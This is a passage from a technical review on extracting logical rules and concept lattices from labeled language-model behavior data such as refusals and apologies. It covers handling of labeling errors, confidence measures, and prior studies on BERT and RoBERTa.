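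Programs that look for fixed phrases make different mistakes. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two refusal detectors on responses by the model Qwen. A list of opening phrases found refusals in 24.5% of the responses, and a trained classifier found them in 29.5%. People read 100 responses that only the classifier had marked as refusals and confirmed 98 of them, so the phrase list had missed about one refusal in six. The study does not report a similar check of the responses that neither detector marked, so the classifier's miss rate is unknown. Its performance on the other three models in the study is also uncertain, because its training examples all came from Qwen.

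Labeling errors mostly destroy rules when they are random, but can create rules when they are systematic. In a pilot test by Mittal, a list of phrases and a language model agreed on whether a response was a refusal in more than 85% of cases. Mittal's program also counts every response under 30 characters as a refusal. In a table with a column for very short responses, "very short → refusal" would therefore be an exact rule regardless of their content.

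Some rows reflect the action of a safety filter rather than a labeling error or the model's behavior. In 2% of the cases Li and colleagues collected, a filter blocked the request, so there was no response to contain an apology. If an analyst enters these cases as refusals, they alone break R → A.

### When the behavior itself varies

An exception may also be real. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. There are two simple ways to tell the difference:

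- Have a second judge or a person label the same response again. Any disagreement comes from the labeling.
- Send the same prompt again. If careful labeling gives different results for the new responses, the behavior varies.

Liu and colleagues sent some prompts ten times each, as separate requests with no shared history. Their refusal rate for Qwen fell from about 30% on the first attempt to below 20% on the tenth, and the rate for Ernie fell from 20% to around 8%. The later figures may count only prompts that the model had refused every time so far, a share that can only fall. This is likelier than their reading, that refusal weakens over successive attempts, because the model had no memory of earlier requests. If the figures were counted this way, at least a third of the prompts that Qwen refused at first got an answer within ten tries.

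An analyst who wants one row per prompt has to decide how many refusals count as refusing. Mittal takes the majority of three responses, while Liu and colleagues require all three to be refusals, because they want a cautious estimate of safety. The choice can matter a great deal:

| Chance of refusal per response | At least one of three | Majority of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
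| 80% | 99% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 99% | 86% |

Mittal also set the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, to zero. Three responses at that setting are almost identical, so we can learn little from their majority about how the model varies in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

Thresholds can preserve a rule about behavior that is reliable but not perfect. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time, and an analyst sends 100 such requests ten times each. With one row per response, the rule "harmful → refuses" holds only if all 1,000 responses are refusals, which has a probability of 0.004%. With one row per request and a column for "refuses at least nine times in ten", the probability that the rule holds is 65%. Lowering the threshold to eight times in ten raises it to 99%.

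The drawback is a weaker statement, since a model that answers two harmful requests in ten can satisfy the last rule. A reviewer who worries about rare failures needs a second column for requests that the model answered at least once.

Repeated labeling can reduce errors in a similar way. If three judges each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Asking the same judge three times about the same response helps much less, because it will probably repeat its mistake.

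### Finding the wrong cells

The most direct remedy is to correct the table. Kuznetsov and Revenko compare each new record with records already known to be correct. Their program finds the largest sets of attributes the new record shares with any of them, and an expert then judges whether these sets imply something the new record contradicts.

Suppose t2 to t8 are correct and the program receives t1 with its apology missing. The largest overlap between t1 and a trusted record is HR, which it shares with t2. Since t2 is the only trusted record with both attributes, the program prompts an expert who knows the model to judge whether a refusal of a harmful request always involves a medical request, an apology and a warning. The expert rejects the medical request and the warning but accepts the apology, which t1 lacks, so someone rechecks t1. The program does not need to compute a basis, and the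 time per record grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

To test the method, Kuznetsov and Revenko changed one to three random cells in a record and counted how often a single question covered all the changes. They did this 1,000 times for each setting on three public datasets.

| Data | Records | One error found | Two errors found | Three errors found | Questions per record with one error |
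|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scans | 267 | 55% | 24% | 13% | 2.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 232 | 71% | 22% | 7% | 11.4 |
| Chess endgames | 3,198 | 79% | 39% | 25% | 8.5 |

The method works best when a record has only one error and resembles many others. It also assumes that the rest of the table is correct and that the expert is never wrong, so a team would first need people to check a few hundred records by hand. At eight questions per record, checking the 3,200 responses of Li and colleagues would still require more than 25,000 questions. It would take less work to recheck only the records that break a nearly exact rule, as the Amsterdam police team did with its reports.

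### Rules with exceptions

An analyst can also accept that the table contains errors and look for rules that hold most of the time. The usual measure is confidence, which the Wikidata study also used:

confidence(X → Y) = |(X ∪ Y)′| / |X′|

The vertical bars stand for the number of records. In the damaged table, three records are refusals and two of those include an apology, so R → A has a confidence of 2/3. An exact implication has a confidence of 1. By convention, a rule also has a confidence of 1 if no record satisfies its premise.

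Data miners call such rules association rules and usually set a minimum for both support and confidence. The rules appeared first in formal concept analysis, according to *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*. Luxenburger (1991) called them partial implications in *Implications partielles dans un contexte*.

The minimum confidence should depend on how often the judge misses the label in the rule's conclusion. If the judge misses 2.6% of apologies, a true rule that predicts an apology will have a confidence of about 97.4%, so a minimum of 95% is reasonable. For a label that the judge misses 17% of the time, the minimum would have to be about 80%. But if 90% of all responses have a label, almost any premise implies it with a confidence of about 90%. A useful rule's confidence therefore has to be clearly higher than the overall rate of its conclusion,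 as well as above the minimum.

Confidence also mixes labeling errors with real exceptions. A value of 97% can mean that the model always apologizes and the judge misses 3% of apologies, or that the judge is perfect and the model leaves out 3% of them. A hand-checked sample makes it possible to estimate the true share p:

p = (confidence − f) / (1 − m − f)

Here m is the share of real apologies that the judge misses, and f is the share of responses without an apology that it marks as having one. If the measured confidence is 97%, m = 2.6% and f = 0, the corrected estimate is 99.6%. The correction works only if the premise labels are correct and the judge is equally reliable for all kinds of responses. It also does not show which responses are real exceptions.

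### Why such rules cannot be chained

Readers can combine exact rules with Armstrong's rules, but those patterns of inference fail once the rules have exceptions. Suppose a table has ten responses to legal questions and 90 refusals:

- Nine of the ten legal responses are refusals, so "legal → refusal" has a confidence of 0.9.
- 81 of the 90 refusals include an apology, so "refusal → apology" also has a confidence of 0.9.
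- The nine refusals without an apology are exactly the nine legal ones, and the tenth legal response does not apologize either.

None of the responses to legal questions includes an apology, so "legal → apology" has a confidence of 0, even though chaining the two rules suggests that most of them would. Adding "legal" to the premise of "refusal → apology" also fails, because "refusal and legal → apology" has a confidence of 0. If the original rules were exact, both derived rules would hold.

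The counts do give a guarantee, though often a weak one. If X → Y has confidence a and Y → Z has confidence b, then X → Z has a confidence of at least

a − (1 − b) × |Y′| / |X′|

In the example, this is 0.9 − 0.1 × 90/10 = 0. With only 20 refusals in total and the same two confidences, the guarantee would be 0.7. A reader therefore needs to know the size of each group as well as the confidence.

Logicians have studied which high-confidence rules guarantee others. *Relative Entailment Among Probabilistic Implications* (Atserias, Balcázar and Piceno, 2019) addresses this question for rules above a fixed confidence threshold. *Deciding Entailment of Implications with Support and Confidence in Polynomial Space* (2012) bounds the memory a program needs to answer it.

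### The Luxenburger basis

Confidences do combine when each step in a chain of rules keeps all the attributes of the step before it. The confidence of the whole chain is then the product of the confidences of its steps. The Luxenburger basis uses this fact to cover the rules that are not exact, which the canonical basis leaves out. It has one rule for each pair of neighboring intents in the concept lattice, leading from the more general intent to the more specific one.

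In the damaged table, the nine intents form 13 neighboring pairs, so the Luxenburger basis has 13 rules. Two of them have a confidence above 1/2:

| Rule | In words | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| R → A | Most refusals include an apology | 2/3 |
| R → H | Most refusals respond to requests labeled harmful | 2/3 |

To find the confidence of any other rule, a program closes the premise, closes the premise and conclusion together, and multiplies the confidences along a path between the two intents. For R → HMAW, the path from R through RA to the full set gives 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, and the path through HR gives the same result. No step has a lower confidence than the whole path, so an analyst can delete all rules below a minimum confidence and still recover every rule above it.

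The basis has restored R → A, but R → H looks equally good by the numbers, even though only the exception to R → A is a labeling error. The exception to R → H is t4, a real refusal of a request that nobody labeled harmful.

The other difficulty is length, because the number of rules grows with the number of intents. Hanika and colleagues report Luxenburger bases of 359,745 and 293,038 rules for Wikidata, while the longest canonical basis for their five themes had 752 rules. But the canonical basis left out some strong patterns, including a rule with 99.9% confidence that covers 18% of the entries.

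Setting minimums for support and confidence can drastically shorten a list of rules. *The Geometric Structure of Topic Models* (2024) uses a minimum support of 3% and a minimum confidence of 50% to describe how research topics occur together. One of its lists has five rules, and the list for the machine learning conference NeurIPS is empty.

### Asking an expert about nearly exact rules

Daniel Borchmann developed these ideas into a method for data with errors in *Axiomatizing Confident ℰℒK gfp-GCIs of Finite Interpretations* (2012). He started from an experiment in which an exact method had encountered errors in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. He proves that a finite basis of high-confidence rules always exists, even in a richer language that can describe relations between objects, such as having a child. His first version of this basis builds on Luxenburger's work and can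 contain redundant rules, so he also gives ways to shorten it.

A basis of this kind must also require every listed rule to reach the minimum confidence, because a rule can have lower confidence than the rules it follows from. In the damaged table, H → R is exact and R → A has a confidence of 2/3, but H → A, which follows from them, has a confidence of only 1/2. *Exploration by Confidence* (Borchmann, 2013) defines a basis that meets this condition as a confident base. Rules that a reader derives from it may still fall below the minimum.

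The same paper adapts attribute exploration so that the program shows the expert every undecided rule that reaches the minimum confidence, including rules that have exceptions in the table. With a minimum of 60%, it would show both R → A and R → H. An expert who knows the model would accept the first, which exposes t1 as a probable error, and reject the second with a counterexample such as t4. The expert thus separates errors from rare but valid counterexamples, which cannot be done from the confidence values alone. Borchmann (2014) describes the expert's task the same way in *Learning Terminological Knowledge with High Confidence from Erroneous Data*.

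Borchmann calls exploration by confidence a heuristic. It cannot find a true rule if errors have pushed the rule's confidence below the minimum. The program also computes confidence only from the original table, so the expert's counterexamples do not change it. One suggested use is to treat the accepted rules as background knowledge for an ordinary exploration that starts with an empty table. For a language model, a search for counterexamples using fresh prompts and carefully checked labels could serve as the expert, which would take far less work than relabeling everything.

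A PAC basis approximates the table as the judge labeled it, so it does not correct labeling errors. Borchmann and colleagues still recommend PAC bases, partly because they consider exact bases of noisy data "futile from the very beginning".

### Unstable concepts and blocks with gaps

Two other remedies work on concepts instead of rules. One uses stability, the measure that the drug safety study used to find faulty reports. In the damaged table, the error has created the concept ({t1, t2, t4}, R). Only two of the eight subsets of {t1, t2, t4} have just R in common, so the concept's stability is 0.25. Every other concept in the table has a stability of at least 0.5.

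Low stability can point to a labeling error, but deleting the concept would not repair the rules. HR would still be an intent without an apology, so R → A would still fail. Stability also helps find only isolated errors. If k refusals lack an apology label, the stability of the concept for refusals can be as high as 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.999 for ten refusals. A judge that misses 2.6% of apologies will miss about 26 in 1,000 apologetic refusals, and the resulting concept will look stable.

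The other remedy is to use fault-tolerant concepts, which are blocks of crosses with a limited number of empty cells, for example at most one in each row and column. This would restore "apologetic refusals" with t1, t2 and t4, since only the apology in t1 is missing. But the same rule would also admit t5, which apologizes without refusing, or t8 instead. The block for H and R could likewise include t4, whose request was not labeled harmful.

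Fault-tolerant concepts generally do not come from a closure operator, and without one there are no pseudo-intents and no canonical basis. They are therefore more useful for finding groups of similar responses than for stating rules. They also overlap in ways that ordinary concepts do not.

### Testing many rules at once

A significance test estimates how likely a rule would be to arise if its premise and conclusion were independent. If the conclusion occurs in a share q of all records, an exact rule with support s would arise by chance with probability of about q^s. Fisher's exact test gives a more precise figure for small tables.

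The usual limit of 5% is far too generous when a program searches through many rules. With 50 attributes, there are 982,450 possible rules that have up to three attributes in the premise and one in the conclusion. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of possible rules, which gives about 0.00000005. An exact rule then needs the following support:

| Share of all records with the conclusion | Support needed |
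|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 160 |

If the judge misses 1% of labels, a true rule with a support of 160 has a 20% chance of remaining exact. For common conclusions, the test should therefore allow exceptions. Suppose 90% of all records satisfy a conclusion, and 297 of the 300 records covered by a rule satisfy it. The probability of a result at least this strong by chance is about one in eight billion, so the rule easily passes.

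The correction is strict because it counts every rule the program could have found. An analyst can avoid much of this strictness by splitting the data, searching for rules in one half, and testing only the best ones in the other. With 50 rules to test, the limit is 0.001, and an exact rule whose conclusion holds in 90% of cases overall needs a support of 66 in the second half instead of 160. All responses to the same prompt should go into the same half, and the test should count prompts instead of responses.

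No significance test can detect a systematic labeling error. If a judge tends to label anything it has already marked as a refusal as an apology too, the rule R → A will pass the test in both halves of the data. Only labels from a different source, such as a person or a search for the word "sorry", can reveal the mistake.

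## What has been found when these methods were applied to language models?

The closest precedent for an implication basis of model behavior is *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023), which extracted rules about whether a model chooses "he" or "she" for people in different occupations. The experiment used two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which are small masked language models from around 2019. They fill in a missing word in a sentence and don't hold conversations.

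Later work extracted decision trees from the same four models. Other researchers have looked for concept lattices in what models have learned about the world, such as which animals can fly. Those lattices are only indirect evidence about behavior.

### Three obstacles

HORN1, the algorithm behind PAC bases, needs to know whether a given set of attributes is possible and whether its current list of rules is complete. Blum and colleagues name three obstacles to using a neural network as the source of these answers:

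1. Nobody can ask a network whether a list of rules is complete. Blum and colleagues used random sampling instead, as programs do for PAC bases.
2. HORN1 works with sets of attributes, but a language model reads sentences. They wrote a sentence template and a lookup table that turns each attribute into a phrase.
3. A network's behavior is unlikely to fit any set of Horn rules exactly.

The third obstacle required a new algorithm. Suppose a model always responds to legal questions (L) with a refusal (R), a warning (W) or both. Of the eight possible combinations of these three labels, only L on its own never occurs. No Horn rule can exclude it, because some legal responses have only a warning, which makes L → R false, and others have only a refusal, which makes L → W false.

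Given L as a counterexample, HORN1 would propose L → RW. It would cut W from the conclusion after seeing a response with L and R, then cut R after seeing one with L and W, leaving a rule with no conclusion. A simpler version of the algorithm deletes failed rules, so it can receive L as a counterexample again. Blum and colleagues show that this cycle can repeat forever.

Their algorithm avoids the loop by storing every counterexample that turned out to be possible. For each impossible combination on its list, it intersects all the stored combinations that contain it. There are three cases:

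- If no stored combination contains it, the algorithm adds a rule that it never occurs.
- If the intersection is larger than the impossible combination, the extra attributes become the conclusion of a Horn rule.
- If the intersection equals the impossible combination, no Horn rule can exclude it. The algorithm moves it to a separate list and excludes it with a rule that contains "or".

In the example, the intersection of LR and LW is L, so the algorithm puts L on the separate list with the rule "L → R or W". It returns only the Horn rules. If the answers to the equivalence queries are exact, these rules are the canonical basis of the Horn envelope, which is the tightest set of Horn rules consistent with the model's behavior.

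### What the envelope leaves out

The envelope in the legal example has no rules at all. The model follows a clear pattern, but the pattern needs an "or".

A 1992 test by Rina Dechter and Judea Pearl, which Blum and colleagues quote, helps predict how much an envelope will leave out. It compares the combinations that occur with all the combinations that intersecting them can produce. Horn rules can be a reasonable approximation if the intersections add only a fraction of the original number, but any Horn approximation will be very poor if they add many times that number.

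For a behavioral table, this means comparing the number of distinct rows with the number of intents. The eight-record table has eight of each, so its rules describe the possible combinations exactly. The proposed table of Blind Refusal data could have up to 10,260 distinct rows and 27,361 intents, a moderate loss.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose an analyst uses ten pairs of opposite labels, such as formal and informal or short and long, and every response has exactly one label from each pair. Responses can then have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of labels. Intersecting two responses that differ on a pair leaves neither label of that pair, so intersections can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. The envelope includes the rule that no response is both formal and informal, but it allows responses that are neither, so about 98% of the combinations it allows can't occur.

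The test counts combinations without weighting them by importance. In the legal example, seven combinations occur and the intersections add only one, so the envelope passes easily even though the missing rule about that combination is the only thing a reviewer would want to know.

Adding a column for "no refusal" would recover this rule. Blum and colleagues use the same method to prove that learning envelopes is hard in general. They add a second attribute for the absence of each original one. "L → R or W" then becomes the rule that L, "no R" and "no W" never occur together, which is a Horn rule. With these extra attributes, the envelope contains all the information in the original formula. An algorithm that could learn every envelope in polynomial time could therefore learn every logical formula in polynomial time, which is known to be hard.

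Their own algorithm can take exponential time. For n attributes, an envelope of m rules and k combinations that no Horn rule can exclude, it needs at most

(2n + 1)(m + k)

equivalence queries. It is therefore fast when k is small, which is also when the envelope leaves little out by Dechter and Pearl's test.

### Which pronouns BERT and RoBERTa chose

The template was "[blank] was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]." The program recorded whether the model gave a higher probability to "he" or "she" in the blank. The 26 yes/no attributes were five periods, nine continents or similar regions, ten occupations and two genders.

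Blum and colleagues chose the occupations after a simpler test of 60 candidates. They filled the template with data about real people from Wikidata and averaged the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" for each occupation. They kept ten with a clear bias, six toward "he" (priest, footballer, banker, lawyer, mathematician and diplomat) and four toward "she" (nurse, fashion designer, dancer and singer).

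They ran the algorithm ten times per model with a limit of 50, 100 or 200 simulated equivalence queries. At 200, all four models produced these five rules in all ten runs:

- nurse, male → contradiction
- priest, female → contradiction
- mathematician, female → contradiction
- footballer, female → contradiction
- banker, female → contradiction

"Contradiction" means that the combination never occurs, so the first rule is that the model never prefers "he" for a nurse. Blum and colleagues conclude that it always prefers "she" by assuming that it always prefers one of the two pronouns. They had to supply this assumption themselves because it is an either/or statement.

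These five rules add little to the simpler test. Their agreement with it is also partly a result of the design, since Blum and colleagues used that test to choose occupations with a clear bias. The more specific rules are more informative. With 200 queries, they included the following:

| Model | Rule | Runs out of 10 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | lawyer, female → Australia | 10 | "She" for a lawyer only if born in Australia |
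| RoBERTa-large | diplomat, female → Oceania | 10 | "She" for a diplomat only if born in Oceania |
| RoBERTa-base | singer, female, 1951–1970 → contradiction | 8 | Never "she" for a singer born in 1951–1970 |
| BERT-base | dancer, male, Europe → contradiction | 7 | Never "he" for a dancer born in Europe |

An average for all lawyers can't show that the exceptions are all in one place. Rules can also combine. BERT-large produced the rule that a male fashion designer was born before 1875 and the rule that he was born in the Americas in eight of ten runs each, so at least six runs produced both. Together, the two rules mean that the model chose "he" for a fashion designer only if the sentence placed the person's birth in the Americas before 1875.

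The specific rules are also less certain. They are true only if the random samples missed no exceptions. Blum and colleagues compared only the rules about occupation and gender with the earlier test. All the rules depend on a single sentence template, and Blum and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a template's tense changed the associations between gender and occupation.

The number of queries also affected the results. With 100 queries, no rule about diplomats appeared in seven or more of the RoBERTa-large runs, but with 200, the rule about Oceania appeared in all ten. Depending on the model, the average run time rose from 70–130 minutes with 50 queries to 723–943 minutes with 200. Blum and colleagues prefer several runs with 100 queries to fewer runs with 200.

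Most of this time was probably unnecessary. The 26 variables have 67 million combinations, but the program generated only those with at most one value per category, to exclude impossible cases such as a person with two occupations. That left 1,980 combinations, or 660 without the pronoun. A program could give the model each of these 660 sentences once, record the pronoun and compute the exact basis from the resulting table. Learning from queries is worthwhile only when there are too many possible inputs to try them all.

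### Decision trees with a guarantee

Because the number of queries was limited, the rules also had no PAC guarantee. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) studied the same four models in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, using a method that provides one. A decision tree starts with a yes/no question, such as whether the person is a nurse, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Several branches can end in the same prediction, so a tree can express "or".

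The TREPAC algorithm gives the language model a random sample of sentences and records the pronouns it produces. It builds a decision tree one question at a time, always choosing the question that best separates the sentences with "he" from those with "she". It stops when the tree reaches a size limit or makes few enough mistakes on the sample.

The guarantee depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the tree may make k mistakes on the sample, and |H| is the number of trees of the chosen size. If the sample contains at least

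(1/ε)[ln(|H|(k + 1)ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k

sentences, and at least k/ε, the tree disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of all sentences with probability of at most δ. Ozaki and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1. For trees with three questions, they put |H| at 3²², because there are 22 attributes. With no mistakes allowed, the formula then gives 124 sentences.

They tried trees with 3, 6, 10 and 18 questions and allowed 0, 5, 10 or 15 mistakes, which required samples of 124 to 546 sentences. The experiment used eight occupations, five periods and nine places, which gave 360 possible sentences, so they could check each tree against the model's answers to all of them. The table shows the averages for trees with ten questions, ten allowed mistakes and a sample of 409 sentences. Fidelity is the share of sentences for which the tree and the model agree.

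| Model | Sentences the tree got wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 14.5 of 360 | 96.0% |
| BERT-large | 3.2 of 360 | 99.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 20.2 of 360 | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.8 of 360 | 97.3% |

The trees did much better than the guaranteed 80%. The guarantee was of little use here, though, because six of the 16 sample sizes were larger than 360, the number of possible sentences. In those cases, asking about every sentence once would have taken fewer queries and left no uncertainty. The guarantee would be more useful for a template with millions of possible sentences, because the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of sentences.

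The results match those of Blum and colleagues. Occupation mattered most, and "nurse → female" was by far the most common rule in the trees, followed by "industrialist → male" and "footballer → male".

A tree with high fidelity can still miss the kind of exception that implications reveal. Each occupation appears in 45 of the 360 sentences, five for each place. If a model chose "she" for one occupation only when the sentence mentioned Australia, a tree that ignored this would lose just 1.4 percentage points of fidelity. A tree also predicts only one column, here the pronoun, while a basis can relate any of the columns.

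Ozaki and colleagues took about 11 minutes to query the base models on 409 sentences and about 21 minutes for the large ones. Building a tree took less than a millisecond. At those speeds, querying all 660 sentences in the earlier experiment would take about 18 minutes for a base model and 35 for a large one.

### Lattices of what a model knows

The other studies build tables whose objects are things in the world, such as countries or animals. The resulting lattice shows how a model organizes its knowledge. It can't show how the model behaves, since a model can represent the ideas of refusing and apologizing accurately and still refuse without apologizing.

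Xiong and Staab (2025) built such tables from the probabilities that BERT models assign to words in *From Tokens to Lattices*. They used templates with two blanks, such as "The [blank] is an animal that can [blank]." The program fills one blank, for example with a behavior, and reads the probability of each animal in the other. It combines the results from three differently worded templates, then enters a cross wherever the rescaled probability exceeds a threshold.

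They compared the results with three reference tables. The last column shows how well the best model recognized which concepts an object belongs to.

| Reference table | Objects | Attributes | Cells with a cross | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and their official languages | 165 | 45 | 2.6% | 0.71 |
| Animals and their behaviors | 354 | 25 | 40.3% | 0.65 |
| Diseases and their symptoms | 122 | 33 | 6.8% | 0.61 |

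The evidence is strongest for languages. In a ranking test, BERT-base put a correct answer first in 75% of cases and among its first ten in 97.5%. A simple baseline that compared the model's internal representations of the two words put a correct answer first in 25%. The lattice also had a concept for regions where people speak both German and French, such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium, although nobody had defined that group in advance.

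The evidence is weaker for animals, where the same kind of baseline reached an F1 of 0.63 with BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text. BioBERT also gave the best result for diseases, which suggests that a model needs to have seen enough text about a subject to do well on it. Adapting the method to models that write text from left to right is possible but awkward, because the blank has to come at the end of the sentence.

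Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, examined the internal representations of three newer models with seven or eight billion parameters. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an attribute such as "can fly" corresponds to a direction in this space. Xiong adds a threshold for each attribute, so an object has the attribute if its point lies far enough in that direction. A concept with several attributes is then the region where all their thresholds are met.

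The paper proves that these thresholds always produce a concept lattice, a step that Xiong notes is a standard result. Every table of crosses has a concept lattice, so the theorem is not evidence about language models. The empirical question is whether the lattice matches what people know about the objects.

Xiong tested this on five sets of terms from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and decided which terms had them. The table shows the range of F1 scores, in percent, across the three models.

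| Domain | Terms | Attributes | F1 for attributes | F1 for hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82–83 | 72–77 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82–83 | 57–71 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 78–80 | 62–76 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 70–72 | 62–68 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 74–75 | 61–70 |

Random directions scored between 45 and 50 for attributes, so the models represent much of this information. But the reference labels came from another language model, so any error it shared with the tested models would count as a success. Larger Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters, did somewhat better on physical things and much better on events and cognition.

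Xiong also tried to compute the concepts directly above and below a pair of words. The results for the concept above were sensible, such as "songbird" for "sparrow" and "robin". The results for the concept below were less convincing. In a concept lattice, the concept below "horse" and "zebra" covers only animals that are both, but Xiong's method returned "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which are zebras.

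Neither of these two studies reports implications, and tables with this many errors would be a poor source of exact ones.

### Turning neurons into columns

The columns of a table can also be a network's neurons. Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, did this with image classifiers. They recorded how strongly each neuron in the last hidden layer responds to each image, and the weights connecting these neurons to the possible classes.

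They first checked whether these two tables of numbers capture what a network does. For 24 networks and 100,000 test images, they assigned each image to the class whose weights were closest to the image's neuron values, then compared that class with the network's own answer. Among the six networks in the paper's main comparison, agreement ranged from 57.5% to 99.9%, and only the smallest was below 94%. Agreement depended heavily on how distance was measured. For the network with 99.9% agreement, another standard measure gave only 31.4%.

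Hirth and Hanika build a table of crosses by choosing a threshold and giving each neuron two columns, one for values above the threshold and one for the rest. They found that the threshold is hard to choose. In tests on pictures of fruit and vegetables, they trained networks with 16 to 512 neurons in the last hidden layer. They report that decision trees built from the crosses imitated the networks well, especially when the neurons could take both negative and positive values. With extra knowledge about the classes, they could also derive rules that describe neurons in ordinary terms.

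The number of columns would be a serious problem for computing an exact implication basis. The 24 larger networks have between 1,024 and 4,096 neurons in the last hidden layer, which would give 2,048 to 8,192 columns. That is far more than any table in the LinCbO tests had, so an analyst would have to select a small group of neurons first.

Single neurons are also hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate a model's internal activity into a larger set of neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) uses formal concept analysis to describe how these neurons relate to human concepts. In its table, each row is a concept, each column is a neuron, and a cross means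 the neuron is active for every example of the concept.

Their experiments used artificial clusters of points in a plane, not a language model. For one concept that no single neuron could separate from the others, the best neuron had an F1 score of 0.41, while a group of four reached 0.85. For a concept that overlapped with three others, the score rose from 0.28 with one neuron to 0.63 with five.

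Part of the difficulty resembles the either/or problem. A group of neurons picks out the points where all of them are active, so it works like the "and" in the premise of an implication. In the main type of autoencoder studied, these points form a region with no dents or gaps, so the group can't exactly match a concept made up of two separate clusters, which would need an "or".

Zhang and colleagues also found that the neurons that best match one concept may match another even better, especially when the two concepts overlap. If someone used these neurons as columns in a behavioral table and named each column after its best-matching concept, the resulting rules could hold exactly for the neurons but be false for the named concepts.

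### Chat models and agents

No published study appears to have computed a canonical basis from a large set of transcripts of a current chat model or agent. Recent work that combines language models with formal concept analysis usually has another purpose. In the exploration of rare diseases, for example, language models answered the questions, but the rules were about diseases. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) compares the two as ways of finding topics in research papers. Its tables use crosses to show which terms occur in which texts, and the results depend heavily on the threshold for a cross. For full papers, a strict threshold removed nearly 97% of the vocabulary. Looser thresholds kept much more of it but produced many concepts.

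Computing time can't explain the gap, since Parikh's transcripts and the Blind Refusal data are both small enough for an exact computation. The experiment on BERT and RoBERTa is therefore still the best evidence that rules of this kind can reveal something about a language model, but it avoided the main difficulties of chat transcripts:

- The output was one of two words, so there was no judge and there were no labeling errors.
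- The program compared fixed probabilities, so the same sentence always gave the same answer.
- The program chose every attribute except the pronoun, so it could have covered every possible input.

A first test on a current chat model could keep most of these advantages. An analyst could write a request with a few blanks, such as the user's age and profession and the subject, and fill them in with every combination. The model would have to begin each reply with "yes" or "no" so that a simple program could label it. Ten responses to each of 660 combinations would make 6,600 responses, and computing the basis would take seconds at most. Repeating the test with differently worded requests would show which rules depend on the template, which the BERT experiment did not establish.

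## Can people review the rules, and do other summaries serve them better?

A person who reviews a model's behavior through a summary has four needs:

- The summary has to be short enough to read.
- The reviewer has to be able to check each item against the records.
- Nothing important should be missing.
- The reviewer needs help in deciding what to read first.

For exact rules, the canonical basis is complete and easy to check, but it is often too long, and its order doesn't help the reader. An analyst can fix some of this. Most other summaries are shorter and allow exceptions, but they don't guarantee completeness.

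### What the canonical basis offers

A program can check an exact rule by searching the table for an exception. The result depends on the accuracy of the labels, so the reviewer also needs the transcripts. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) found that, for one type of attack on AI agents, the success rate according to a language model judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate observed when the code ran.

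Because the basis is complete, at least one record breaks any rule that doesn't follow from it. For example, H → M doesn't follow from the basis of the eight-record table, and a program can show the reviewer a record that breaks it (t1). With an incomplete list, the reviewer couldn't tell whether such a rule was false or the search had overlooked it.

The guarantee covers only exact rules among the existing columns. Rules with exceptions need a separate list, such as the Luxenburger basis.

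The basis has no redundant rules, but for real tables with about 50 columns it can still contain thousands. Next Closure lists them in an order determined by the sequence of the columns, not by importance. For the eight-record table, the five rules have supports of 3, 1, 2, 1 and 2, in that order, so the second rule a reviewer would read is supported by only one record.

Deleting a rule can also remove unlisted rules that depend on it. Suppose a reviewer crosses out R → A because it seems obvious. The rule RAW → HM is still on the list, but it now applies only to refusals already known to include an apology. It no longer follows that a refusal with a warning always answers a harmful medical request (RW → HM). That rule was never listed, so nobody would notice its loss. The four remaining rules allow three sets of attributes that the full basis excludes: R, RW and MRW.

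### Repairing the list

Shorter premises and full conclusions make the list easier to read and reduce the effect of deleting a rule. The shortened list for the eight records was R → A, H → RA, M → W, MA → HRW and RW → HMA. If a reviewer deletes R → A, the other four rules allow only one additional set, R alone, because RW → HMA now includes the apology in its conclusion and no longer needs another rule to add it.

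Ordering the rules by support puts the best-attested ones first. But support also favors common and uninteresting behavior, so a reviewer who cares about one outcome, such as wrong answers, should first select the rules that end in it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two measures for this purpose:

- Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall under a pattern.
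- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers under the pattern divided by the number of correct ones.

When an exact rule predicts errors, no correct answers meet its premise, so its coverage is its support divided by the total number of errors. Ranking such rules by support therefore gives the same order as ranking them by coverage.

Rules can also overlap in the records they cover. In the eight-record table, H → R covers two of the three refusals (t1 and t2), and MA → R covers only t2, so a reviewer who has read the first rule finds no new refusals under the second. A program can therefore list the rule with the most support first, then repeatedly add the rule that covers the most records not yet covered, and put the rules that add nothing at the end.

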